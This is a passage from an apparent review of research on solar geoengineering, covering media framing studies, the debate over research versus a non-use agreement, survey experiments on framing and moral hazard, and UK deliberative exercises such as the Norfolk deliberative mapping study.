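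An older security concern is that a rogue actor, such as a "green-finger" billionaire or a desperate island state, could start solar geoengineering alone. Möller thinks such a programme could begin but doubts that it would last, since stronger states could stop it and the upkeep would exhaust most budgets. The finding that the Salata Institute reported in November 2026 supports this view. The rogue-actor scenario therefore seems less plausible, but competition between great powers remains possible.

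The rivalry frame could itself encourage governments to prepare for deployment, because a government that believes its rivals are preparing has a reason to do the same, even if the belief is wrong. The frame also presents countries without aircraft fleets or large research budgets mainly as places where the effects occur.

### What counts of news articles show

Several researchers have catalogued the frames used in news coverage. Porter and Hulme (2013), in *The emergence of the geoengineering debate in the UK print media*, identified seven in the UK national press: innovation, risk, governance and accountability, economics, morality, security, and justice. These frames could apply to many other issues, although Porter and Hulme had expected to find ones specific to geoengineering. Journalists seem to have fitted the new subject into familiar kinds of story.

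Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, analysed 71 US news articles from 2014 to 2022. They checked each article for ten frames and recorded whether each frame was favourable or unfavourable. Risk appeared in 87% of the articles, usually as a warning about unknown or uncontrolled effects. Just over half discussed environmental effects or whether the method was natural. About 40% covered its effectiveness or moral hazard, and about a third covered governance or national security. Justice, cost and the suspicion that the technology serves the fossil-fuel industry came up less often. Moral hazard and national security were almost always points against the technology.

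This differs greatly from the early trade press, with its metaphors of sunshades and parachutes. The two studies examined different kinds of publication, so they do not show that the media as a whole had turned against the technology. But the US coverage gives little support to the fear that enthusiasts had closed down the debate.

Bolsen and colleagues also describe Jacobson's work on articles and editorials from 1991 to 2016. One device she identified was the "decoy option", an extreme proposal that a writer mentions so that readers will dismiss it and find another form of geoengineering reasonable by comparison. Simply counting frames would miss this device because it depends on the order in which the article presents the options.

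*Framing Solar Radiation Modification* (Carabajal, Lisanti and Nasi, 2025) collected 88 English and Spanish articles from 2022 to 2024 about Make Sunsets, a US start-up that had carried out a release in Mexico without prior consent. Innovation and techno-optimism was the most common frame, at 38.1%, followed by climate justice at 29.8% and risk at 25%. The researchers could not tell which frame predominated in the remaining 7.1%. The innovation category included publicity stunts and the "cooling credits" that the company sold, so it may have ranked first partly because the study focused on an attention-seeking start-up.

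They also found that 39.5% of the experts quoted in the articles were from the United States and very few were from Latin America and the Caribbean, even though the release took place in Mexico. Only 26% of the quoted experts were women. Of the institutions cited, 55% were from the Global North, 20% were from the Global South, and the rest were international organizations.

Counts like these show which descriptions circulate and who supplies them, but not whether readers believe them. A frame that appears in 87% of articles may change fewer minds than one that appears in 10%. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. Bolsen and colleagues let one article count towards several frames, while Carabajal and colleagues sorted articles by their predominant frame.

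### Contested names

The word "geoengineering" is also disputed. According to Möller, people often call a technique "geoengineering" to stress that it is unusual, and call the same technique "mitigation" or "adaptation" to make it sound familiar. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, said it would stop using "geoengineering" because the word covered both carbon removal and sunlight reflection, which work quite differently.

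Others have proposed replacement terms. In 2011, a US task force used "climate remediation", which suggests cleaning up damage. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) adopted "climate cooling", and the organisers of an October 2026 meeting in Reykjavik chose "stabilization". Opponents have their own vocabulary, such as *Geopiracy*, the title of a 2010 report by the campaigning organization ETC Group.

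Of the last two terms, "stabilization" is the more misleading. "Cooling" describes the effect with the strongest evidence, although it omits the changes in rainfall. "Stabilization" implies a result that nobody has shown the technology can deliver, and ending a programme abruptly would destabilize the climate. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* (2026) notes that people in the field have not agreed on the term. DSG, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, is a non-profit founded by Shuchi Talati.

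Names also have practical effects. Möller argues that authoritative scientific reports act as a kind of informal governance, because they define what negotiators can discuss. Governments have grounds for proposing a resolution if a report presents geoengineering as a single subject that needs rules, but they may find nothing to regulate if it breaks the subject into unrelated techniques.

### The case for research, from Crutzen to Reykjavik

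Paul Crutzen's 2006 editorial in the journal *Climatic Change* set the pattern for the modern case for solar geoengineering research. He argued that scientists should study the benefits and risks because attempts to lower emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful" and people might need an "escape route" if warming got out of control. He did not present solar geoengineering as the preferred solution. Many accounts credit him with breaking a taboo, but Möller considers this too simple because reports to US governments had discussed the idea since 1965, and changes in climate science's relationship with the state also contributed to the later growth in research.

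The Royal Society's 2009 report added the conditions that solar geoengineering should never substitute for emissions cuts, that governance should come before deployment, and that governments needed more research before making any decisions. It also said that social, legal and political issues would matter as much as technical ones. These conditions made research easier to defend, because someone could support it and still oppose deployment.

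Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, argued that ignorance about solar geoengineering is dangerous. If scientists never test the technology, a government that panics about climate damage may deploy it anyway, relying on claims that nobody has checked. Research might show that the method is unsafe. Even if it only uncovered more uncertainty, it would discourage politicians from expecting an easy fix. This argument should appeal to people who dislike solar geoengineering, since it does not depend on the technology working.

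In *Solar Climate Intervention*, a set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology, Duncan McLaren of Lancaster University said he thought Bodansky and Parker overestimated what research could teach. He argued that most modelling studies assume away the technical and political limits that would make carefully adjusted deployment impossible, so more of them could strengthen unrealistic hopes. He added that small experiments could not settle how the climate would respond. He also rejected the choice between restricting research and expanding it, and instead proposed research under binding international standards, with public engagement beforehand.

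The economist Joseph Aldy, replying in the same place, supported Bodansky and Parker and questioned the logic of moral hazard. He argued that climate policies already compete with one another. For example, solar panels make energy efficiency less valuable, and adaptation reduces some of the harm from failing to cut emissions. He also pointed out that the moral hazard argument assumes governments weigh their options rationally and are already cutting emissions by the right amount, which they plainly are not. He thought the prospect of blocking sunlight might even alarm people into doing more to cut emissions. That is possible, but a government that already neglects emissions cuts may be especially likely to use solar geoengineering as an excuse. Surveys of individuals can test only part of this dispute.

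Supporters also rely on comparing the risks of solar geoengineering with the risks of warming. McLaren, in *Politics of 'risk-risk' climate discourse*, observes that this comparison can be seen either as common sense or as a way of framing the debate so that only one conclusion is possible. The result depends largely on which futures are compared. Solar geoengineering that works as planned will look good beside warming that nobody does more to limit. A fairer comparison would also include badly managed geoengineering and faster emissions cuts.

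Parson and Keith (2024) reported that many bodies were by then calling for more research and consultation. The change was visible at the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies, a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted the summit, whose stated aim was to help people predict, prepare for and prevent catastrophic climate risks. Heatmap News counted more than 250 participants from six continents. Joshua Elliott, who directs the programme, told its reporter that "we are screwed" and that the existing approach could no longer lead to a safe and fair climate.

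Elliott's reasoning is close to Crutzen's, but follows 20 more years of disappointing emissions cuts. That record strengthens the premise that governments are failing, but it does not show that solar geoengineering would be the best response.

Talati and her colleague Whitney Peterson left the summit with mixed feelings. They wrote for DSG that nearly every conversation came back to solar geoengineering, whatever the official subject. The organisers had offered travel funding to Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders, but people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities were still a small share of attendees, and Reykjavik is expensive and hard to reach. Peterson and Talati also noticed some participants pushing to speed up the field with fewer constraints. DSG helped run a session on research ethics at the summit, so this criticism came from participants in the field who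 want the science to be better understood.

### The non-use proposal and the replies to it

The most organised opposition began in January 2022, when the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues published an article calling for an international non-use agreement, together with an open letter that hundreds of researchers have signed. They ask governments to make five commitments:

1. National funding agencies would not support the development of solar geoengineering technologies, at home or through international institutions.
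2. Governments would ban outdoor experiments.
3. They would not grant patents on the technologies.
4. They would not deploy the technologies, even if others had developed them.
5. They would oppose making solar geoengineering a policy option in international institutions, including in IPCC assessments.

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign opposes solar geoengineering mainly because it considers the risks unacceptable and believes that current international institutions cannot govern deployment fairly and effectively. Biermann and colleagues also cite moral hazard.

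The argument that institutions are too weak to manage deployment is the hardest to answer, because it would hold even if climate models were perfect. Someone would still have to choose a temperature for the whole world and hold other governments to it for decades. Critics of this argument can reply that the same institutions may also be too weak to enforce a ban, but a ban would require less of them. Governments agreed to prohibit biological weapons without first having to agree on how much of any weapon to use.

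In an opposing open letter in February 2023, more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, called for research into sunlight reflection, including small field experiments. They stated that this did not mean they supported using it. *Toward an Evidence-Informed, Responsible, and Inclusive Debate on Solar Geoengineering* (Parson et al., 2024) responds directly to Biermann's article and argues that the proposal would restrict efforts to gather evidence about the technology's risks and benefits.

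The two sides disagree partly about what the proposal would stop. According to the proposal, it would not restrict legitimate climate research. But a model of how sulfate particles behave can be used both to understand volcanoes and to plan injections, and the first commitment does not specify which studies count as "development". It also covers only public money. If governments stopped funding the subject while companies carried on, outsiders would find it harder to examine the remaining work. The bans on outdoor experiments and patents would apply to companies too, but only in countries that joined.

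### Does research lead to deployment?

The **slippery slope** is the worry that research builds momentum towards use, whatever the research finds. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* explains that critics usually raise it against field experiments, however small, rather than research in general. They worry about two mechanisms. One is "normalization", in which treating solar geoengineering as an ordinary option makes its use more likely even if the evidence does not justify it. The other, which Möller describes, is that research creates vested interests and commitments until deployment seems the only course left.

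Bodansky and Parker reply that the experience of the 2010s counts against the slippery-slope argument. Their first of two cases is ocean iron fertilization, a proposed way to remove carbon dioxide by adding iron to the sea. The iron feeds algae, which absorb carbon, and some of that carbon sinks when the algae die. Critics warned of a slippery slope there too. But more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers and funders turned to other forms of carbon removal. In a later survey of experts who favoured using several carbon-removal methods, fewer than 10% wanted to include iron fertilization.

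This is good evidence against the claim that research always leads to use, but weaker evidence that research alone stopped the method. Möller describes growing protests against the experiments and excitement about selling carbon credits from them. In 2008, the governments that were parties to two treaties, one on biodiversity and the other on dumping at sea, adopted decisions to discourage private companies from going ahead. Commercial interest had appeared before the science was settled, much as critics would predict. Because the disappointing results and the political resistance came at the same time, the case does not show how much each contributed to stopping the method.

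Stratospheric aerosol injection may also be less likely than ocean iron fertilization to fail clearly. Researchers could test from ships whether iron makes algae grow and carbon sink, whereas small aerosol experiments might keep producing encouraging but incomplete results.

Bodansky and Parker's other case is the United Kingdom. After the Royal Society's 2009 report, the government had plenty of information about solar geoengineering and funded three research projects. They ended in 2014, and nobody had renewed them by the time Bodansky and Parker wrote in 2021. UK emissions had meanwhile fallen by over 30%, and the country had set a legally binding net-zero target.

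The first part of that record is now out of date, since UK public funders have returned to the field. But a gap of several years is still hard to reconcile with strong momentum, and research is not the same as deployment. Critics could answer that the early projects trained specialists and made the subject respectable, so money came quickly once warming passed 1.5 °C in a single year. Nobody can test this explanation, because the decade can't be rerun without those projects. Möller reports that some scholars think "uphill struggle" describes the field better than a slippery slope.

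Neither case involved a company with tens of millions of dollars at stake in deployment, as Stardust Solutions now has. The experience of the 2010s therefore suggests that university research does not automatically lead to deployment, but it is a poor test of what commercial investment might do. If vested interests are the main danger, limits on patents and private finance address it more directly than a ban on releasing a kilogram of particles.

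### Is solar geoengineering compatible with democracy?

Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix* that the effects of solar geoengineering would be uneven and uncertain, causing conflicts within existing institutions. They also argue that a system acting on the whole planet would need autocratic control, and that economic forces would come to shape it. In their view, the motives for using it would be mixed and would change over time, so a programme that began as protection for vulnerable people might not remain one.

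In *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) reject the idea that technologies have built-in politics. They consider democratic institutions resilient enough to handle disputes over solar geoengineering, and doubt that the technology would necessarily concentrate power or give experts too much of it. They also deny that people have a basic democratic right to opt out of collective decisions. But they do not claim that solar geoengineering is likely to be democratic in practice.

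That concession brings the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Szerszynski and colleagues describe pressures that would make democratic control difficult, and Horton and colleagues show that these pressures would not make it impossible. The pressures also vary with the method. Möller classes stratospheric aerosol injection as a "centralized" technique, because a few actors in a few places could change the global climate. Marine cloud brightening would need many more actors, so the worry about autocracy applies less to it.

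The main disagreement is over opting out. Citizens of a democracy cannot opt out of national defence or interest rates, but few people consider either undemocratic, and citizens can vote out the government responsible. A farmer in Mali could not vote out an American or Chinese government that had altered the rains. Solar geoengineering would not create this problem, since those governments' emissions already affect the farmer without consent, but it would make the imposition deliberate. Horton and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger within a democratic country than between countries, where most of the people affected would have no vote.

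## Survey experiments on wording and on moral hazard

A framing experiment tests whether the wording of a description changes readers' minds. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, which read the same text except for the wording of one description and then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and other respects. If their answers differ by more than chance would usually produce, the wording is probably the reason.

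Chance produces larger differences between small groups than between large ones. Suppose participants rate their support on a 7-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 points. Even if the description had no effect, the average ratings of two groups of 130 people would differ by up to about 0.4 points in 19 out of 20 experiments. A gap of 0.2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, while a gap of 0.8 would be hard to attribute to it. Researchers usually report a p-value, which is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the one measured if the description made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. To compare studies that used different scales, they express effects in standard deviations. In this example, a gap of 0.3 points would be an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

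### What people think before they read anything

Most participants in these experiments form their opinion on the spot. For *Fast, cheap, and imperfect?* (2017), Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner surveyed 1,000 US adults in October and November 2016. Nearly 57% said they were "not at all familiar" with solar geoengineering, yet 67% supported using it and 81% supported research.

The questionnaire probably contributed to those high figures. Its introduction called emissions cuts expensive and then presented solar geoengineering as "another potential solution", and the description that followed mentioned no risks. The answer scale had no neutral point, and Mahajan and colleagues asked anyone who was unsure for a best guess. In *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, Bolsen and colleagues (2022) also gave one group of Americans a short description without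 risks. Their scale, however, had a midpoint meaning "not sure", and the average answer was close to it. The 2016 survey therefore does not show that two-thirds of Americans had decided they wanted solar geoengineering. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering*, a study of Singapore and the United States, notes that people often express concern when they learn about aerosol injection.

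Opinion also differs between countries. Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and found that familiarity with climate-intervention technologies, including solar geoengineering, was generally low. People in the Global South were more favourable towards these technologies than people in the Global North. Respondents in the Global South were younger on average and felt more threatened by climate change, which helped to explain the difference. But they also worried more that the technologies would undermine emissions cuts, and that solar geoengineering would divide the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries.

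Smaller studies found a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues report that Sugiyama and colleagues (2016) found participants in countries such as China, India and the Philippines more open to using solar geoengineering than those in Japan, South Korea and Australia. These results complicate the argument about justice because supporters can cite greater approval in the Global South, while campaigners can cite greater worry about who bears the risk, often among the same people. They also limit what the framing experiments can show, since nearly all of them took place in the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany.

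### Does it help to sound natural?

Supporters often explain aerosol injection by comparing it to a volcano. In the summer of 2013, Corner and Pidgeon tested whether comparisons to nature make people more favourable to geoengineering. They gave 412 people in the UK a factsheet ending with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version, the scientist called a machine for removing carbon dioxide an artificial tree and said that reflective particles would imitate a volcano. In the other, the scientist referred to industrial machinery and to injecting particles into the atmosphere.

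People who read the natural version supported geoengineering slightly more. The published statistics imply an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, with p below 0.05. But when Corner and Pidgeon analysed support together with two other general questions about geoengineering, the overall difference was not significant.

Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar test within their US survey. All three groups read that solar geoengineering would spread particles such as sulfate aerosols to reflect sunlight. One group also read that Mount Pinatubo had released such particles naturally and cooled the planet by 0.5 °C. Another also read that some factories already emit them as a by-product. Neither addition significantly changed support for using or researching solar geoengineering.

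The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain this:

- **Technology.** The UK text described carbon removal as well as aerosol injection, and the main question asked about geoengineering as a whole. The artificial tree may have won people over without any help from the volcano. The US text covered only aerosols.
- **Strength of the contrast.** The UK researchers used different language to describe the technologies themselves. The US researchers kept the same technical description for everyone and added a sentence about where similar particles come from.
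- **Comparison text.** The UK experiment had no neutral version. "Industrial machinery" may have put people off, in which case the natural wording only looked attractive beside it. In the US experiment, learning that factories already emit the particles may have made them seem familiar.
- **Outcome measure.** UK participants could choose a neutral answer on a 5-point scale. US participants had to choose one side on a 4-point scale, which might hide a small shift among people with no firm view.

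Chance is another possibility. UK participants who read the natural version gave slightly more favourable answers on every measure, but the differences were small.

A 2026 study makes the first explanation more likely. Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* (2026) reports that psychologists and environmental scientists asked 1,000 Americans about ten climate measures, from tree planting to nuclear power. Perceived naturalness predicted support better than perceived risks or benefits did. In a second survey, the researchers varied the descriptions of four of the measures. According to University of Michigan's *Clearing the air* (2026), some participants read that direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide with machines, works the way leaves absorb the gas, while others read about an industrial process with synthetic filters. Natural wording raised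 support for all four measures, though less for solar energy, which people already knew well.

The study gives good reason to think that comparing carbon removal to a tree makes it more appealing, but it did not include solar geoengineering. Comparing solar geoengineering to a volcano is less reassuring, because volcanoes kill people. Comparisons to nature may help a technology only when they bring to mind something pleasant.

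### Favourable and unfavourable messages

Messages about risk have the clearest effects. In July 2021, Bolsen and colleagues randomly assigned 1,075 Americans to eight groups of roughly 120 to 150. A control group read only a neutral definition. A second group also read that top American scientists recommended studying solar geoengineering because it could be a fast and fairly cheap way to buy time. A third read about a "controversial report" recommending the research, and about scientists who feared droughts, famines and damage to the ozone layer. A fourth read both sets of arguments under a neutral headline.

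| Text, compared with the neutral definition | Support for research (7-point scale) | Anxiety about research (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | No significant change | −0.31 (p = 0.04) |
| Unfavourable | −0.85 (p = 0.01) | +0.29 (p = 0.05) |
| Both | −0.60 (p = 0.01) | +0.35 (p = 0.02) |

The favourable text, which used the "buying time" frame, made people less anxious but no more supportive. The unfavourable text lowered support for the research by almost a full point, and adding the favourable arguments did not cancel out the drop. Beforehand, 102 people had rated the two messages about equally effective (4.92 and 4.81 on a 7-point scale), so the favourable message was not obviously weaker.

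Some features of the design may have exaggerated the difference. People who read both messages always saw the favourable one first, so the risks were fresher in their minds when they answered. The unfavourable text also called the report controversial, which could lower support even without any mention of droughts and famines. The measure of support combined a question about funding the research with one about whether its consequences would be good or bad. Someone who has just read about famine will probably answer the second question more negatively, whatever they think about funding.

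Even with these reservations, the asymmetry is large enough to take seriously. It was similar across parties, and the unfavourable text lowered support by about a point among both Republicans and Democrats. Adding a paragraph on how scientific research solves practical problems reduced this drop by more than half. A paragraph warning that politics distorts research did not significantly increase it.

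In the 2023 study that catalogued frames in US news, Bolsen and colleagues also tested messages that combined those frames. They questioned participants twice, about five days apart, because an effect measured a minute after reading might disappear by the next day. They described the effects on beliefs and general support as "powerful and durable". Five days is long enough to rule out a passing reaction, but a public debate lasts for years, and people in it can look for other sources and argue with their friends.

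Since warnings about risk already dominate US coverage, these results suggest that growing publicity will not automatically make the technology more popular.

### The messenger's party

*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) compares the influence of the messenger with that of the wording. It uses a conjoint experiment, which changes several features of a message at once. The experiment showed 2,123 registered US voters messages from a researcher or a podcaster aligned with one of the two main parties. The messages presented solar geoengineering as a complement to emissions cuts, a substitute for them or a source of moral hazard.

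On a 0-to-10 scale, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own side 1.03 points more than one from the other side, and Democrats 1.26 points more. The frame hardly affected support in either party. Democrats trusted the messenger slightly less when the message presented solar geoengineering as a substitute.

Changing the messenger affected support for the technology much less than it affected trust. Republicans' average support rose from 3.48 to 3.85 when the messenger shared their party, and Democrats' rose from 5.54 to 5.95. The gap between the parties was about two points whoever was speaking. People's existing beliefs mattered more than the messenger, and the messenger mattered more than the frame.

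All participants read a message about termination shock last. Republicans' support was then 3.48, compared with 3.76 when a message presented solar geoengineering as a complement. For Democrats, the figures were 5.62 and 5.79. Some of the difference may reflect the order of the messages.

These small framing effects are compatible with the large ones in the 2022 experiment because Magistro and colleagues compared different accounts of how solar geoengineering relates to emissions cuts, while Bolsen and colleagues compared a neutral definition with a list of disasters.

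### Does hearing about it weaken support for emissions cuts?

If moral hazard works through public opinion, people who learn about solar geoengineering should become less willing to cut emissions. As Aldy suggested, the prospect of blocking sunlight might instead alarm them into wanting bigger cuts, a possibility Merk and colleagues (2016) called a "clarion call". Experiments by Merk and colleagues and by Cherry and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for it, while one by Raimi and colleagues (2019) found evidence of moral hazard. A larger US experiment in April 2024 found neither effect on support for policies. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

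| Experiment | Country | What people read | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | Germany | Information about aerosol injection | Willingness to pay to offset their own emissions | Increased |
| Raimi and colleagues | United States | News articles calling solar geoengineering a major solution, a minor one or a possible disaster | Support for policies to cut emissions | Fell after the "major solution" article, among conservatives and moderates |
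| Cherry and colleagues | United States | Information about solar geoengineering | Support for a carbon tax | Increased among people with egalitarian and communitarian values |
| Preregistered experiment | United States | Balanced information about aerosol injection, a message about cutting emissions, both or neither | Average support for eight policies | No significant change |

The differences between the texts explain much of the disagreement. In the article that lowered support, Raimi and colleagues told people that with solar geoengineering "we wouldn't have to do much more" to prevent the worst effects of climate change. Readers who believed this had a sensible reason to want fewer emissions cuts. A more moderate article, which said people would still have to do more, did not lower support. The result therefore shows what might happen if politicians or companies oversold the technology,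 not that people lose interest in emissions cuts as soon as they hear about it. Bolsen and colleagues add that Raimi's participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so they may not represent the country.

The evidence for a clarion call is also weaker than it looks. In their main analyses, Merk and Cherry and their colleagues adjusted for answers that participants gave after reading the information. This can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if the information makes some people more worried about climate change, researchers who compare only equally worried people are no longer comparing the similar groups that random assignment created.

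Merk's experiment still has the advantage of measuring something closer to behaviour than an opinion is. Its participants may have wanted to offset more because they doubted that solar geoengineering would work, because it made climate change seem more urgent, or because they wanted to avoid its use. Mahajan and colleagues report that Merk and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for any of these explanations.

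The preregistered experiment, with 2,509 participants, provides the best evidence on attitudes. Its text described aerosol injection as a potentially useful measure with known risks, without saying whether it should replace emissions cuts. All the estimated effects on policy support were slightly positive, and none was significant. The largest reported difference, for people who read about both aerosol injection and cutting emissions, was 0.053 standard deviations (p = 0.099). This implies that the data are reasonably compatible with effects from about −0.01 to 0.12 (the 95% confidence interval). A substantial fall in support is therefore unlikely, at least among people who also read about cutting emissions.

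The information did change some other beliefs. People who read about aerosol injection became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts (by 0.144 standard deviations) and more likely to agree that delay could force people to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.195 standard deviations; p < 0.001 for both). This is a mild "clarion call" effect, because people saw the problem as harder but their support for policies hardly changed.

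Claims about particular political groups are less reliable. Cherry and colleagues found the increase among egalitarians and communitarians, who often lean left. In the preregistered experiment, support seemed to rise slightly among people who were not liberals and among those least worried about climate change, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance. Raimi and colleagues found that support fell among conservatives and moderates. The studies used different texts and measures, but their results point in opposite directions, so they are not a sound basis for planning a campaign.

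Asking people directly whether moral hazard will occur raises a separate problem. Mahajan and colleagues asked half of their participants whether they agreed that knowing about solar geoengineering would motivate society to cut emissions "more", and asked the other half the same question with the word "less". People who saw "more" were more likely to expect extra effort, apparently because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Surveys in which people say they fear moral hazard may therefore partly reflect the wording of the question.

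### Why attitudes cannot settle the question

The experiments suggest that solar geoengineering is unlikely to make voters lose interest in emissions cuts while they hear balanced accounts of it. But moral hazard could also work through governments and companies, which could cut emissions less without any change in public opinion. A finance minister might postpone an expensive programme to cut emissions because solar geoengineering seemed to make delay safer. An oil company might use the same argument to lobby against a carbon tax. Negotiators could accept a weaker climate target in return for money to develop the technology. A few hundred people could make all these decisions, so a survey of the public would not detect them.

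Those people also face different incentives. Someone answering a questionnaire gains nothing by choosing weaker climate policies, whereas a company that sells fossil fuels may earn billions from a delay. Even buying a carbon offset, which is a small and voluntary purchase, is weak evidence of how a legislature would vote on closing coal mines.

Policy decisions also depend on what decision-makers expect other people to do. Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran games with real payments and found no moral hazard in the participants' own behaviour. But participants making policy decisions expected others to reduce their efforts, and this discouraged them from using geoengineering. A government might reject solar geoengineering because it feared a public reaction that would never happen. It might also cut its own emissions less because it expected other governments to do the same.

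The experiments also concern a technology that nobody has deployed at scale. Reading a short text in 2024 is very different from living through a decade in which temperatures stop rising while greenhouse gases continue to build up. Cooler summers could remove the most visible reason to cut emissions, or thousands of geoengineering flights a day might keep climate change in the news. Either effect could be much stronger than anything measured in a survey.

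Researchers could learn more by following national budgets, climate targets and corporate lobbying as the technology develops. Bodansky and Parker made a start on this by using the UK's emissions record. But many other things affect a country's emissions, and researchers can't randomly assign solar geoengineering programmes to some countries and not others.

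## What people say when they are given time to deliberate

Surveys about solar geoengineering mainly record opinions that people form on the spot. In a **deliberative exercise**, members of the public receive information and discuss the issue before giving their views, over several hours or days. Often only a few dozen people can take part, but the organisers hear the reasons behind each answer. They may learn, for example, that someone who would tick "support" on a questionnaire means "only if other countries agree".

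**Upstream engagement** means holding such discussions before a technology is settled, while researchers are still defining the problem, which is the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) lists the questions it should raise: what the technology is for, who needs it, who owns it and who will be responsible if things go wrong.

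They also give three reasons for involving the public. People in a democracy should have a say, decisions may win more trust if the public helps shape them, and people outside science may raise concerns that experts consider trivial. The second reason warrants some caution, since a sponsor who wants people to accept a technology has a motive to steer the discussion toward acceptance.

UK researchers did most of the early work. The Natural Environment Research Council and other bodies sponsored the first large exercise, Ipsos MORI's *Experiment Earth?* (2010). A separate group of about 30 people met for two days in each of three places. Participants preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight, and wanted any method to be controllable and reversible. Critics soon objected to how the organisers had presented the options, and later exercises tried to correct this.

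### Mapping the options in Norfolk

*Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) describes the most structured of these exercises, held in Norfolk, England, in 2012. Deliberative mapping adds group discussion to the scoring and weighting used in multicriteria mapping, and takes members of the public and specialists through the same steps.

The researchers recruited through an online survey about "global environmental challenges" that did not mention geoengineering, so that people would not volunteer because of strong views on it. They chose 14 respondents with a mix of ages, occupations and opinions about the causes of climate change, and 13 took part. They excluded people with environmental expertise, because 12 specialists from universities, charities, industry and government were appraising the same options separately.

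Earlier studies had mostly assessed geoengineering alone or compared one type with another. The Norfolk researchers instead asked how to respond to climate change, and gave everyone seven options:

- voluntary low-carbon living
- offshore wind
- a new carbon market
- biochar, a charcoal-like material that stores carbon in soil
- machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air
- stratospheric aerosol injection
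- business as usual

Participants could add other options, and the citizens chose large-scale tree planting and nuclear fusion. Adaptation was not a separate option. Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013) explain in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal* that adaptation measures such as flood defences deal with particular local effects and so cannot be compared directly with measures against climate change itself. This is reasonable, but a government deciding how to spend its money would still have to make that comparison.

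The citizens developed criteria for judging the options, working first alone, then in pairs, then in separate groups of men and women. They ended up with 32 criteria, covering effectiveness, the environment, feasibility, cost, safety, social effects and ethics. The specialists produced 61, but safety was not one of their main categories.

Several weeks later, the citizens questioned two of the specialists, a volcanologist and a manager from a conservation charity. They then gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion. The gap between the two scores shows how uncertain the citizens were. Finally, they weighted the criteria by importance.

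To get an option's overall result, the researchers multiplied its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and added up the answers:

*R*ᵢ = Σ *S*ᵢ꜀ × *W*꜀

Here *R*ᵢ is the overall result for option *i*, *S*ᵢ꜀ is its score on criterion *c*, and *W*꜀ is the weight of that criterion. Calculating *R*ᵢ separately for the optimistic and pessimistic scores gives each option a range.

The invented scores below, out of 10, show why the range matters.

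| Criterion | Weight | Offshore wind, worst case | Offshore wind, best case | Aerosol injection, worst case | Aerosol injection, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 50% | 5 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Safety | 30% | 7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Fairness | 20% | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.8** | **6.8** | **2.0** | **8.3** |

Aerosol injection scores higher than wind if everything goes well, by 8.3 to 6.8, but much lower if everything goes wrong, by 2.0 to 5.8. Someone who saw only the midpoints, 6.3 for wind and about 5.2 for aerosol injection, would think that wind was moderately better and miss how much more aerosol injection's score depends on how things go.

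The preferred option also depends on the weights, so two people can agree on every score and still prefer different options. If a participant gives effectiveness 10%, safety 50% and fairness 40%, wind scores higher even in the best case, by 7.4 to 6.9.

In the real exercise, low-carbon living and offshore wind ranked clearly highest, aerosol injection and business as usual ranked lowest, and the other three options fell in between. The men's and women's groups produced similar rankings, and so did most of the specialists, although those from industry put air capture first.

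Mitigation options generally ranked above geoengineering. The exception was the carbon market, which did no better overall than the two carbon-removal options, partly because the women's group scored it very low. Bellamy and colleagues suspect that the women misunderstood the option, since they had talked about wars over carbon credits.

Citizens ranked aerosol injection low, although few doubted that it could lower temperatures and they scored it highly for effectiveness. They marked it down for its possible effects on the weather and because nobody could refuse it. "What if someone didn't want it above them?" one woman asked. The specialists, by contrast, rated its effectiveness as poor or very poor.

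The ranking is better evidence of what people value than of which policy would achieve most. The citizens ranked low-carbon living first and gave it the highest score for effectiveness, even though they doubted that many people would adopt it voluntarily. They may have been imagining what would happen if everyone did. Their comments on aerosol injection were mostly about deployment, although the researchers had defined it as a programme of research and development.

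### Accepting a test without accepting the technology

The SPICE project's proposed balloon test raised the narrower question of whether people who disliked aerosol injection could still accept a harmless experiment related to it. Pidgeon and colleagues held workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half, with 32 people in total.

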